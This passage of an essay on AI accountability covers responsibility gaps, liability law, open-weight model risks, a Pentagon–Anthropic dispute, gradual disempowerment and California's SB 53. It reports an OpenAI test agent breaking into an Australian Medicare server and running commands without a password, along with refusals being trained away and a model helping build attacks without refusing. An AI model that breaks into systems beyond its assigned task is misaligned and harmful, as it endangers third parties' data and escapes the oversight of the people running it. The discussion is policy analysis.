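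Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), denies that technology creates a gap. He objects to the premise about what responsibility requires, and treats responsibility as a flexible practice that can accommodate new kinds of machine. The executive can ask the lift company for an explanation, and can expect an apology and a repair, even if nobody there could have predicted that he would spend half an hour on the 34th floor. This argument is persuasive about explanations and apologies, but less so about blame. When a toddler breaks a neighbour's window, the parents apologise and pay, but the neighbour may still think the parents did nothing wrong.

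Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), avoid this confusion by dividing the problem into four:

- a culpability gap, when nobody can fairly take the blame for a harm
- a moral accountability gap, when the people involved can't explain to one another what happened and why
- a public accountability gap, when officials can't explain their decisions to citizens
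- an active responsibility gap, when the people who design or use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or aren't able or motivated to fulfil it

Matthias was writing about the gap in culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take that gap seriously, but they reject his conclusion that traditional ideas of responsibility can't overcome it. They would design systems and organisations for meaningful human control, so that fewer harms fall outside anyone's control. They also warn against expecting a new law or a technical tool to fix everything. Distinguishing between the gaps is useful because they need different remedies. For example, dismissing a programmer would not explain to a shopkeeper why a tax office's system picked her for an audit.

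In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist but argues that they are not always bad. In a tragic choice, a person will wrong somebody whatever they do. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it. A doctor who chooses between them may carry that decision for the rest of her life, but she doesn't have to if a machine chooses. That seems humane to the doctor, but the gap would also benefit the hospital's managers if they had bought too few ventilators. Danaher's argument therefore works only where nobody's earlier neglect made the choice necessary.

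People can also close a gap in responsibility by accepting it voluntarily. Nyholm and Lang argue that in healthcare, where doctors may use systems whose reasoning they can't inspect, the people involved should take some responsibility for errors that aren't strictly their fault. A clinic might promise patients that it will explain and put right its cancer detector's errors. But the organisations most willing to promise this may not be the ones whose systems do the most harm.

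### The person closest to the machine

People want someone to blame for a harm, and they may settle for whoever was nearest. Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator takes the blame for the failure of a system they barely controlled, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

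On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software variously classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the label changed, it ignored her earlier positions, which it needed to predict where she was going. Its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had programmed a one-second delay before hard braking to keep false alarms from stopping the car suddenly.

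The last safeguard was Rafaela Vasquez, who sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The Board found that she had looked down for about a third of the trip and looked up only about a second before the crash. It named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's inadequate assessment of risks, its poor supervision of operators and its failure to deal with their tendency to relax when a machine does the driving.

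In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The case only partly fits Elish's description. Vasquez had a brake pedal, and the police concluded that she could have avoided the crash if she had been watching, so she was not simply a scapegoat. But people at Uber decided to rely on one person's attention to make up for the software's defects. They asked her to watch for an event that almost never happened, and Wolfe's experiments with rare objects showed that people do this badly even when they try. It seems fair that she took some of the blame, but it is much harder to see why she was the only person charged with a crime.

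### Paying without being to blame

Uber reached a settlement with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of the crash. It paid them an undisclosed sum, and no court had to decide whether anyone at the company had behaved badly.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm, and it can exist without blame. Matthias mostly discussed the two together, which makes his responsibility gap look wider than it is. Under negligence law, a victim must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, so negligence is fairly close to blame. Under strict liability, the victim must show that the defendant's activity or defective product caused the harm, and being careful is no defence. In many countries, a person who keeps a tiger has to pay anyone it bites, however good the cage was. A court that applies strict liability to a learning machine doesn't need to know whether anyone could have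 predicted what the machine would do.

Even negligence law can deal with some surprises, as *Moffatt v. Air Canada* shows. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could book at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the site said the airline didn't give the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused to refund him, and he took the case to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

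Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. In February 2024 it ordered the airline to pay the customer about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the case would have been just as easy to decide if a badly edited web page had misled him. That similarity makes it instructive, because the tribunal could hold the airline responsible without finding the person there who was to blame for the chatbot's statement.

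### Europe's two directives

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two laws on liability. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue under ordinary fault rules. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's breach of duty had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

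The other proposal became law as the revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that go on the market after that date. Earlier products stay under the old rules.

The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. When courts decide this, they have to consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after sale. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Matthias concluded nearly the opposite, that unpredictability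 relieved the maker of responsibility.

Matthias imagined a robot dog, a more advanced version of Sony's AIBO, that learns to gallop to save its battery and runs into a small child. Under the new directive, the parents would have to prove that the robot was defective, that the child was injured and that the defect caused the injury. If they make a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the technology is so complex that full proof would be excessively difficult, they may need to show only that the defect or the causal link is likely, and the manufacturer then has to rebut it. The manufacturer can't avoid liability on the ground that the robot learned to gallop after it left the shop, as long as the manufacturer still controlled the software.

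The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data that people don't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so neither the executive in the lift nor Moffatt could recover anything under it. It also doesn't cover discrimination by a bank's loan system. The abandoned directive would have made such claims easier to prove, and they now depend on each country's fault rules. Free and open-source software is also exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity.

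A manufacturer may also escape liability by showing that the scientific knowledge of the time didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. A version of Matthias's argument can therefore serve as a legal defence. It may not succeed, since developers know that learning systems pick up behaviour nobody intended, but courts haven't yet ruled on that. Finland and Luxembourg didn't allow this defence under the 1985 directive, and the new directive lets countries keep such exceptions.

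### An email to a public inbox

On 19 June 2026, an AI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had told the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails that the government gave to parliament, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already failed to get private data from another agency. On the Medicare site, it found a way to run commands on the server without a password, and it read some internal files and created a small test file.

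OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen any patient's records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct consequences minor, but people were more worried about the delay.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks in | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has a record of it | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 29 |
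| The prime minister's office hears of it | 19 September | 9 |
| Albanese tells the public | 24 September | 5 |

For most of the first two months, nobody could have taken responsibility for the breach because nobody seems to have known about it. OpenAI found it only when it reviewed old test runs after the attack on Hugging Face. The government hadn't noticed it either, and in the Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese says the government will examine why in its investigation.

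The 29 days that followed are harder to excuse. OpenAI sent its warning to an address for the public to report security flaws, and staff at Services Australia didn't see it for almost 36 hours. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to anyone affected. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that, by his account, staff had thought of it as a technical matter and so wrote to technical people. That sounds like the active responsibility gap, because someone at OpenAI knew that its software had broken into a foreign government's computer, but apparently nobody there thought it was their job to tell the government.

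OpenAI answered for the breach first by email and then, 109 days after it happened, in parliament. The Straits Times reports that Sam Altman declined to appear (*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). The government has been slow to answer too. It published its review's 18 recommendations on 10 November but withheld the report, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason.

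Nobody has been taken to court over what the agent did. Australia's main offence of unauthorised access to data requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI did. Federal police told the inquiry that they hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The case shows a culpability gap in the criminal law. A person who did what the agent did could go to prison, but the agent can't, and the people who ran it seem to have lacked the required intent and knowledge.

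The review recommended that officials consider a "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says it would apply when a company's model does something harmful and the company hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said there should never be an argument "that someone didn't know the computer was loaded". Such an offence would avoid Matthias's argument, because it would punish a company for poor precautions, which it can control, even if nobody had foreseen the particular break-in. Much would depend on which steps count as reasonable. A company might well fall short if it ran an agent on the open internet without the usual safeguards and didn't check what it had done until eight weeks later.

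Companies currently decide for themselves whether to report such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The government plans to introduce such a law in 2027, along with a regulator that can impose large penalties. The AI researcher Toby Walsh doubts that fines will work on companies this rich and wants the people in charge to be criminally liable (Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) relays his remarks from the Guardian).

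### Letting people act and making them pay

Liability can leave people free to use AI without making strangers bear the cost. Take again the AI tool that is worth $2,000 a year to its user and has somewhere between a 0.05% and a 0.5% chance each year of causing $1 million of damage to others. If the user is strictly liable for that damage, no official has to decide in advance whether the tool is safe enough. She would pay, on average, between $500 and $5,000 a year in damages, so she has a reason to find out where in that range the tool falls, and she probably knows more than an official does about how she uses it.

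She also has a reason to make it safer. Suppose the chance is 0.5%, and that for $300 a year she can limit what the tool may do without her approval, which cuts the chance to 0.1%:

without the limit: $2,000 − 0.5% × $1,000,000 = −$3,000

with the limit: $2,000 − $300 − 0.1% × $1,000,000 = $700

She buys the limit and keeps using the machine. A ban would have prevented the damage, but she would have lost the benefit. If she had been completely free to use the machine without liability, she would have had no selfish reason to spend the $300.

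If the developer could have built in the same limit for ten cents per customer, it makes more sense to charge the developer than the user, and the developer will pass the cost on in the price. Greg Sadler makes this argument in EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), a press release for a report he led. He compares making Australian businesses responsible for flaws in other people's models to telling drivers to install their own airbags. The argument is weaker when a user has removed the developer's safeguards, like a driver who has taken the airbags out.

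The arrangement depends on the defendant being able to pay. Suppose the user owns only $50,000. She can't lose more than that, so with a 0.5% chance of losing it, she expects to lose $250 a year. She therefore uses the tool without the limit, even though it does an average of $5,000 of damage a year. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Compulsory insurance, which most countries require of drivers, helps because an insurer who understands the risk would charge her about $5,000, or much less if she bought the limit. But then she can't use the tool until an insurer agrees to cover her, which is a mild form of asking permission.

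Very large harms cause the same problem for rich companies. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a new model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its own expected loss is $50 million. It has a financial reason to spend only up to $50 million on prevention, even though spending up to $5 billion would be worthwhile. In the worst case, the damage might also leave no working courts to hold the company liable.

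Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the larger risk the company took. The Medicare breach shows why ordinary damages wouldn't be enough. The agent read some aggregate statistics and file names, so compensation would be trivial, but an agent that gets round a refusal on one server might do so on a more important one. But judges would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can do that properly. If they are right, insurers can't price the risk either.

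Finally, somebody has to trace the harm to its cause. If only one breach in ten comes to light, a company pays for a tenth of the damage it does. Courts could make up for this by multiplying the damages by ten, but that would mostly punish companies that look for their own mistakes and admit them. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent its email. Information Age reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day searching its records for similar incidents and had notified over 100 organisations. A rival that never looked would save that money and might never face a claim. This is a good reason to make reporting compulsory and to treat prompt reports leniently, as Australia's review suggests.

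OpenAI had records to search, but if someone runs an altered open-weight model on a home computer and uses it to break into a clinic, the clinic may never learn which model it was or who ran it. In that case, strict liability would not help the clinic, because it could not find anyone to sue.

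## Whether free use harms others, and what restriction costs

A clinic that has nobody to sue has to depend on its own defences or on limits to what attackers can obtain. Such limits are hardest to apply to open-weight models. A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a failed safeguard or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, it permanently gives up all these options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute. Users can also often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, as the retired nurse did.

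### What publication adds

A person who wants to make a poison already has libraries, search engines and closed chatbots. That an open model would also help him doesn't show how much harm its release does. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed measuring marginal risk, the risk that publication adds to what people could already do with closed models or older technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their test, which someone worried about break-ins at clinics might apply like this:

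1. Specify the threat, such as unskilled criminals who lock patients' records and demand a ransom.
2. Estimate how often they would succeed without open models.
3. Find out how well existing defences, such as backups, would limit the damage.
4. Look for evidence of how much the release adds.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

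Suppose 1,000 criminals attempt a computer break-in every year. With existing tools 20 of them succeed, and with the new model 26 do, so the model's marginal risk is 6 break-ins a year. If better backups would make 4 of those 6 harmless, only the other 2 are a reason to restrict the model.

Kapoor and colleagues found too little research to establish the marginal risk for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Researchers disagreed, they found, partly because their studies had examined different steps in assessing this risk. More than two years later, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available.

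The test can also make a large danger look small. If each release raises the number of successful break-ins by 10% over the release before, every developer can truthfully report a small addition. After ten releases, though, the 20 break-ins have become

20 × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 52

So evaluators also need to compare new models with a fixed baseline. The risk can grow after publication as users alter the model. The same framework recommends agreeing in advance on what should trigger a new evaluation, which would at least warn defenders.

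### How far open models lag behind

If an open-weight model can do something that closed models could do a year ago, defenders have had a year to prepare for it. The research organisation Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag in general ability, using its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the leading model hadn't been clearly better. The average lag was four months.

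Epoch used a lenient standard for catching up. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead at least 5% of the time. If the open model must instead have the higher score outright, the lag is six months. Epoch adds that its method may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies don't always release their best models.

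AISI tested models' hacking ability by giving them 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and by having them attack simulated computer networks. One simulated attack, on a company, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open model at the time was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a newer figure for its successor.

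| Test | Open-weight model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | best available each day | 4 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Simulated networks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | under 7 months |
| Hacking index, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released during most of 2025, so it concluded that the gap was narrowing. The October figure makes that conclusion less certain, though the two organisations used different tests.

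None of these figures measures how much damage open models do. AISI's test networks had no active defenders, and it warns that its results don't predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. According to The Decoder, AISI and CAISI later tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it was better than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models, and that it helped develop attacks without refusing.

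The lag between closed and open models matters because defenders need time to fix weaknesses. Suppose a hospital needs eight months to replace a vulnerable records system, and starts when a closed model reveals the weakness. If open models are ten months behind, the hospital finishes two months before they can reveal the same weakness. If they are four months behind, the hospital is exposed for four months to anyone with a downloaded model.

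Sometimes defenders have much less time. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's code before users receive them. Epoch reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. Skilled people can also work backwards from a fix to the flaw it repairs, so the marginal risk comes from people who couldn't have done this before, or couldn't have done it as cheaply. Epoch's experiment didn't measure how many such people there are. A browser maker could remove much of the danger by delivering its fixes faster, which is the kind of defence Narayanan and Kapoor prefer.

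### A trial with 153 beginners

Results about hacking don't carry over to biology, where a person has to do physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, had 153 people with very little laboratory experience work in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off.

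The participants attempted five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second came close. People with AI got further through the tasks at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. But the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

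The result is reassuring, but much less so than it looks. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished in either group that the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success from AI. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made beginners 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

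A government could reasonably reach opposite decisions about the same model at the two ends of that range. To use invented figures, suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a beginner working without AI causes an epidemic costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $100 million a year. If AI multiplies the chance by 1.4, it adds $40 million a year. A multiplier of 2.62 adds $162 million, and one of 0.74 saves $26 million.

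The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. But its participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and more practised users might do better.

The trial is a poor guide to the models of late 2026, and Hong and colleagues warned against using it to estimate the worst case. It also tested only closed models. But open models have since caught up with those in the trial, at least in general ability. On Epoch's index, GPT-5, the strongest model the participants used, scores 150.0, and Kimi K2.6, which anyone could download from April 2026, scores 151.6. So whatever help the trial's models gave beginners is probably now available to anyone with the hardware to run an open model.

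### Who loses when governments restrict models

Restriction takes benefits away from people who do no harm. AISI notes that organisations can run an open model without sending their data to its developer, adapt it to their own work, and rely on it because nobody can change or withdraw it. Kapoor and colleagues add that open models spread the power to make decisions about AI beyond the companies that build it.

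Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the July attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster. He says a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Both may be right about different organisations, since most clinics lack the engineers Hugging Face has to put a new model to work overnight.

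Restrictions should also face a version of the marginal-risk test, which compares what would happen with and without a new law. GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 all come from Chinese companies. An American or European ban on publishing such models would stop companies at home and might make foreign models harder to find, but determined criminals could still download them. If the ban stopped 1 of the 6 extra break-ins in the earlier example, its supporters could claim credit only for that one.

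A further cost is that restriction leaves fewer people in charge of who may use capable AI. Suppose five companies offer a model that a newspaper needs to search leaked documents, and each has a 20% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is

0.2⁵ ≈ 0.03%

But if one official can order all five to refuse, the newspaper's access depends on that official. An open model already on the newspaper's computer would protect it from both.

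### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Department of War (the Pentagon) and Anthropic have spent most of 2026 fighting over this kind of power. The Department began using Claude in March 2025. Anthropic later agreed to drop every restriction on military use except its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to its court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave the company until 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused. In March he designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed the Department to bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the Department.

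Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, explaining the government's case to CNBC on 20 November. He said the Department's suppliers include companies that develop weapons, so a product they may not use to develop weapons is a risk to its supply chain. There is also a democratic argument for his position, because voters elect the president who commands the armed forces and did not elect Anthropic. A general might reasonably dislike depending on software whose maker can decide which lawful operations it will support.

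But the Department could have dealt with that by buying another model. It went further and told its contractors what they could use. Tori Noble and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, object to this in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (2026). They call the Trump administration's approach to AI safety haphazard at best and unconstitutional at worst, citing its treatment of Anthropic.

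Two courts have reached different results, partly because the laws differ. One law is about sabotage by an "adversary", while the other covers manipulation by "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct the law covers | an "adversary" | "any person" |
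| Ruling in 2026 | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Effect | a permanent injunction blocks this designation | the Department may exclude Claude from its contracts |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by making an example of Anthropic for criticising it. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with her conclusions. But they held that under the law they were applying, the risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the military needed.

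That reading is very broad. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had given up its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after delivery, but the majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't treat "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. She seems right on this point, because a supplier who announces in advance what its product won't do is behaving very differently from one who hides a flaw in it.

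Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear its case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court still hadn't decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

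Judge Lin's finding is good evidence that officials can misuse a power over AI companies. But it is only one case, and the company involved could afford to sue, whereas a small developer might have given in. The company won one of its two lawsuits and later sold shares to the public at a valuation of nearly $2 trillion.

An open-weight model would have spared the Department much of its worry, because its maker couldn't have changed it after delivery and the military could have trained away its refusals. But then no company could have refused to let the military use the model for mass surveillance, and a company's refusal is sometimes a check on the government.

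### Losing influence one sensible decision at a time

People could also lose power without anyone attacking a hospital or punishing a company. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that ordinary improvements in AI could gradually remove people's influence over the economy, culture and the state, and that this could end in catastrophe. The argument doesn't need a hostile machine or a sudden leap in ability. Nor does it need anyone to favour a deliberate handover. It works roughly like this:

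1. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI systems become cheaper or better at some of this work, and competition pushes companies to delegate to them, as in Dean Ball's hypothetical company.
3. Most people earn a smaller share of the economy's income, so businesses have less reason to provide what they want.
4. Governments get more of their taxes from automated businesses and, as Ball warned, depend less on citizens' cooperation.
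5. AI systems produce more of what people read, watch and discuss, so ideas can spread widely without being good for people.
6. Each change makes the others harder to reverse. Automated businesses can pay for lobbying, governments that live on their taxes hesitate to regulate them, and citizens who get their news from AI find it harder to organise.

Every decision along the way can be sensible for whoever makes it. Suppose the owners of ten companies can each gain 3 by putting AI in charge, but each time one of them does so, all ten lose 0.5 because people have less say over the economy. An owner who delegates gains 3 − 0.5 = 2.5, whatever the others do. So all ten delegate, and each ends up with

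3 − 10 × 0.5 = −2

People may not notice what they are losing, because they can get richer at the same time. If the economy grows from 100 to 1,000 and total wages grow from 60 to 90, workers have 50% more to spend. But their share of income has fallen from 60% to 9%, and businesses will mostly be trying to please someone else. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a worse outcome of the same process, in which AI displaces people from paid work and they can't afford basic necessities.

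*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. This assumption is open to doubt because chip factories and power stations need stable societies, and mass unemployment could cause strikes, riots or a change of government long before people had lost the ability to resist. The process might then stop, or it might turn into a sudden crisis, which would be a different problem but still a serious one.

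Another reply is that somebody has to own the automated businesses. If everyone held shares in them, perhaps through pension funds, people could still have an income after losing their wages. That would help with step 3, but shareholders who can't follow what a company does have little control over it. And if a few people owned nearly all the shares, everyone else would lose influence to those owners rather than to machines. Someone might also reply that people can ask their own AI systems to help them organise against all this, which seems plausible as long as those systems work for them and not for the companies that run them.

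The argument describes a plausible mechanism, but nobody has shown how strong it is, so it gives more reason to watch for the process than to predict a catastrophe. It is difficult for defenders of free use who rely on the harm principle, because no single decision to delegate need harm anyone. It is equally difficult for supporters of strict licensing, because most people could lose their bargaining power sooner if only a few companies and governments may run capable models. Being able to switch off every machine wouldn't help if doing so would cause too much damage. Kulveit and colleagues call for regulation and international coordination. They also call for ways to strengthen people's influence, which neither side has worked out in much detail.

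### Evidence that should change minds

A better biology trial could move a fair-minded person on either side. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing the core tasks, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. Doubling the internet group's odds would raise its success rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%. The usual approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

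n ≈ (1.64 + 0.84)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.123 × 0.877) ÷ (0.123 − 0.066)² ≈ 320

That is about four times as many as Hong and colleagues had. Suppose a trial of this size tested current open-weight models. If people with the models finished several times as often as people without them, someone who favours free publication should accept limits on models with those abilities. Someone who favours limits should stop using biology as a reason to restrict models of that generation if the trial found almost no effect.

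For hacking, investigators would need to record which model the attackers used and whether they could have carried out the attack without it. A series of attacks that only a particular release made possible would be strong evidence for restriction. If an open model matched Mythos Preview and successful attacks on hospitals didn't rise over the following year, that would be evidence for free use. The evidence would be weaker if hospitals had spent heavily that year on rushed preparations, since the release would have caused that cost too.

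Supporters of restriction should also consider how officials use the powers they already have. If the full appeals court leaves the September ruling in place, the Department will be able to exclude a supplier over its terms of use without showing that the supplier meant harm. That should make people more reluctant to give officials the power to license models. If the court overturns the ruling, the risk of abuse will look more manageable.

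To measure gradual disempowerment, researchers could track the share of income that people earn from work and check whether unpopular uses of AI end when voters object. A town could also switch off its AI systems for a week each year to see whether its staff can still run the town without them. If wages kept their share of income and towns passed this test, there would be less reason to worry about delegation to AI. If towns began to fail, even someone who trusts people to choose their own tools would have a reason to want some of those choices made collectively.

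Some of this evidence will come too late to inform the decision. Nobody can recall a published model that proves dangerous, whereas legislators can repeal a restriction that proves unnecessary, though officials are usually reluctant to give up powers. This is a reason to test the most capable models especially carefully before publication, but a much weaker reason to restrict models that add little to what people can already download.

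## How laws combine duties on developers with rights of users

Legislators who want the most capable models tested carefully, but little interference with everyone else, have to decide whom a law should address. They can put duties on the companies that make models, regulate particular uses whatever the model, or hold people liable for harmful outcomes and otherwise leave them alone. They can also limit the government itself by requiring officials to have strong reasons before they restrict what people do with computers.

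Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot to choose his tenants, and it turns away everyone with a foreign surname. A law on makers might have required the developer to test the chatbot for this before releasing it. A law on uses would set rules for how the landlord checks any software that selects tenants. Under a law on outcomes, nothing would happen until a rejected applicant sued. A limit on government would matter only if officials tried to stop the landlord from using the chatbot. They would then have to show that no milder measure would prevent the discrimination.

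Most governments mix these approaches. The EU has rules for model makers, imposes product liability, and has postponed its duties for high-risk uses until December 2027. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so the rules depend largely on each state's laws.

### Promises that California can enforce

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A common rule of thumb for estimating this number is

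training calculations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × tokens

where a token is a word or part of one. A model that uses 1 trillion weights for each of 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ calculations, so it just passes the threshold.

The strictest duties apply only to developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation.

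A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of these ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
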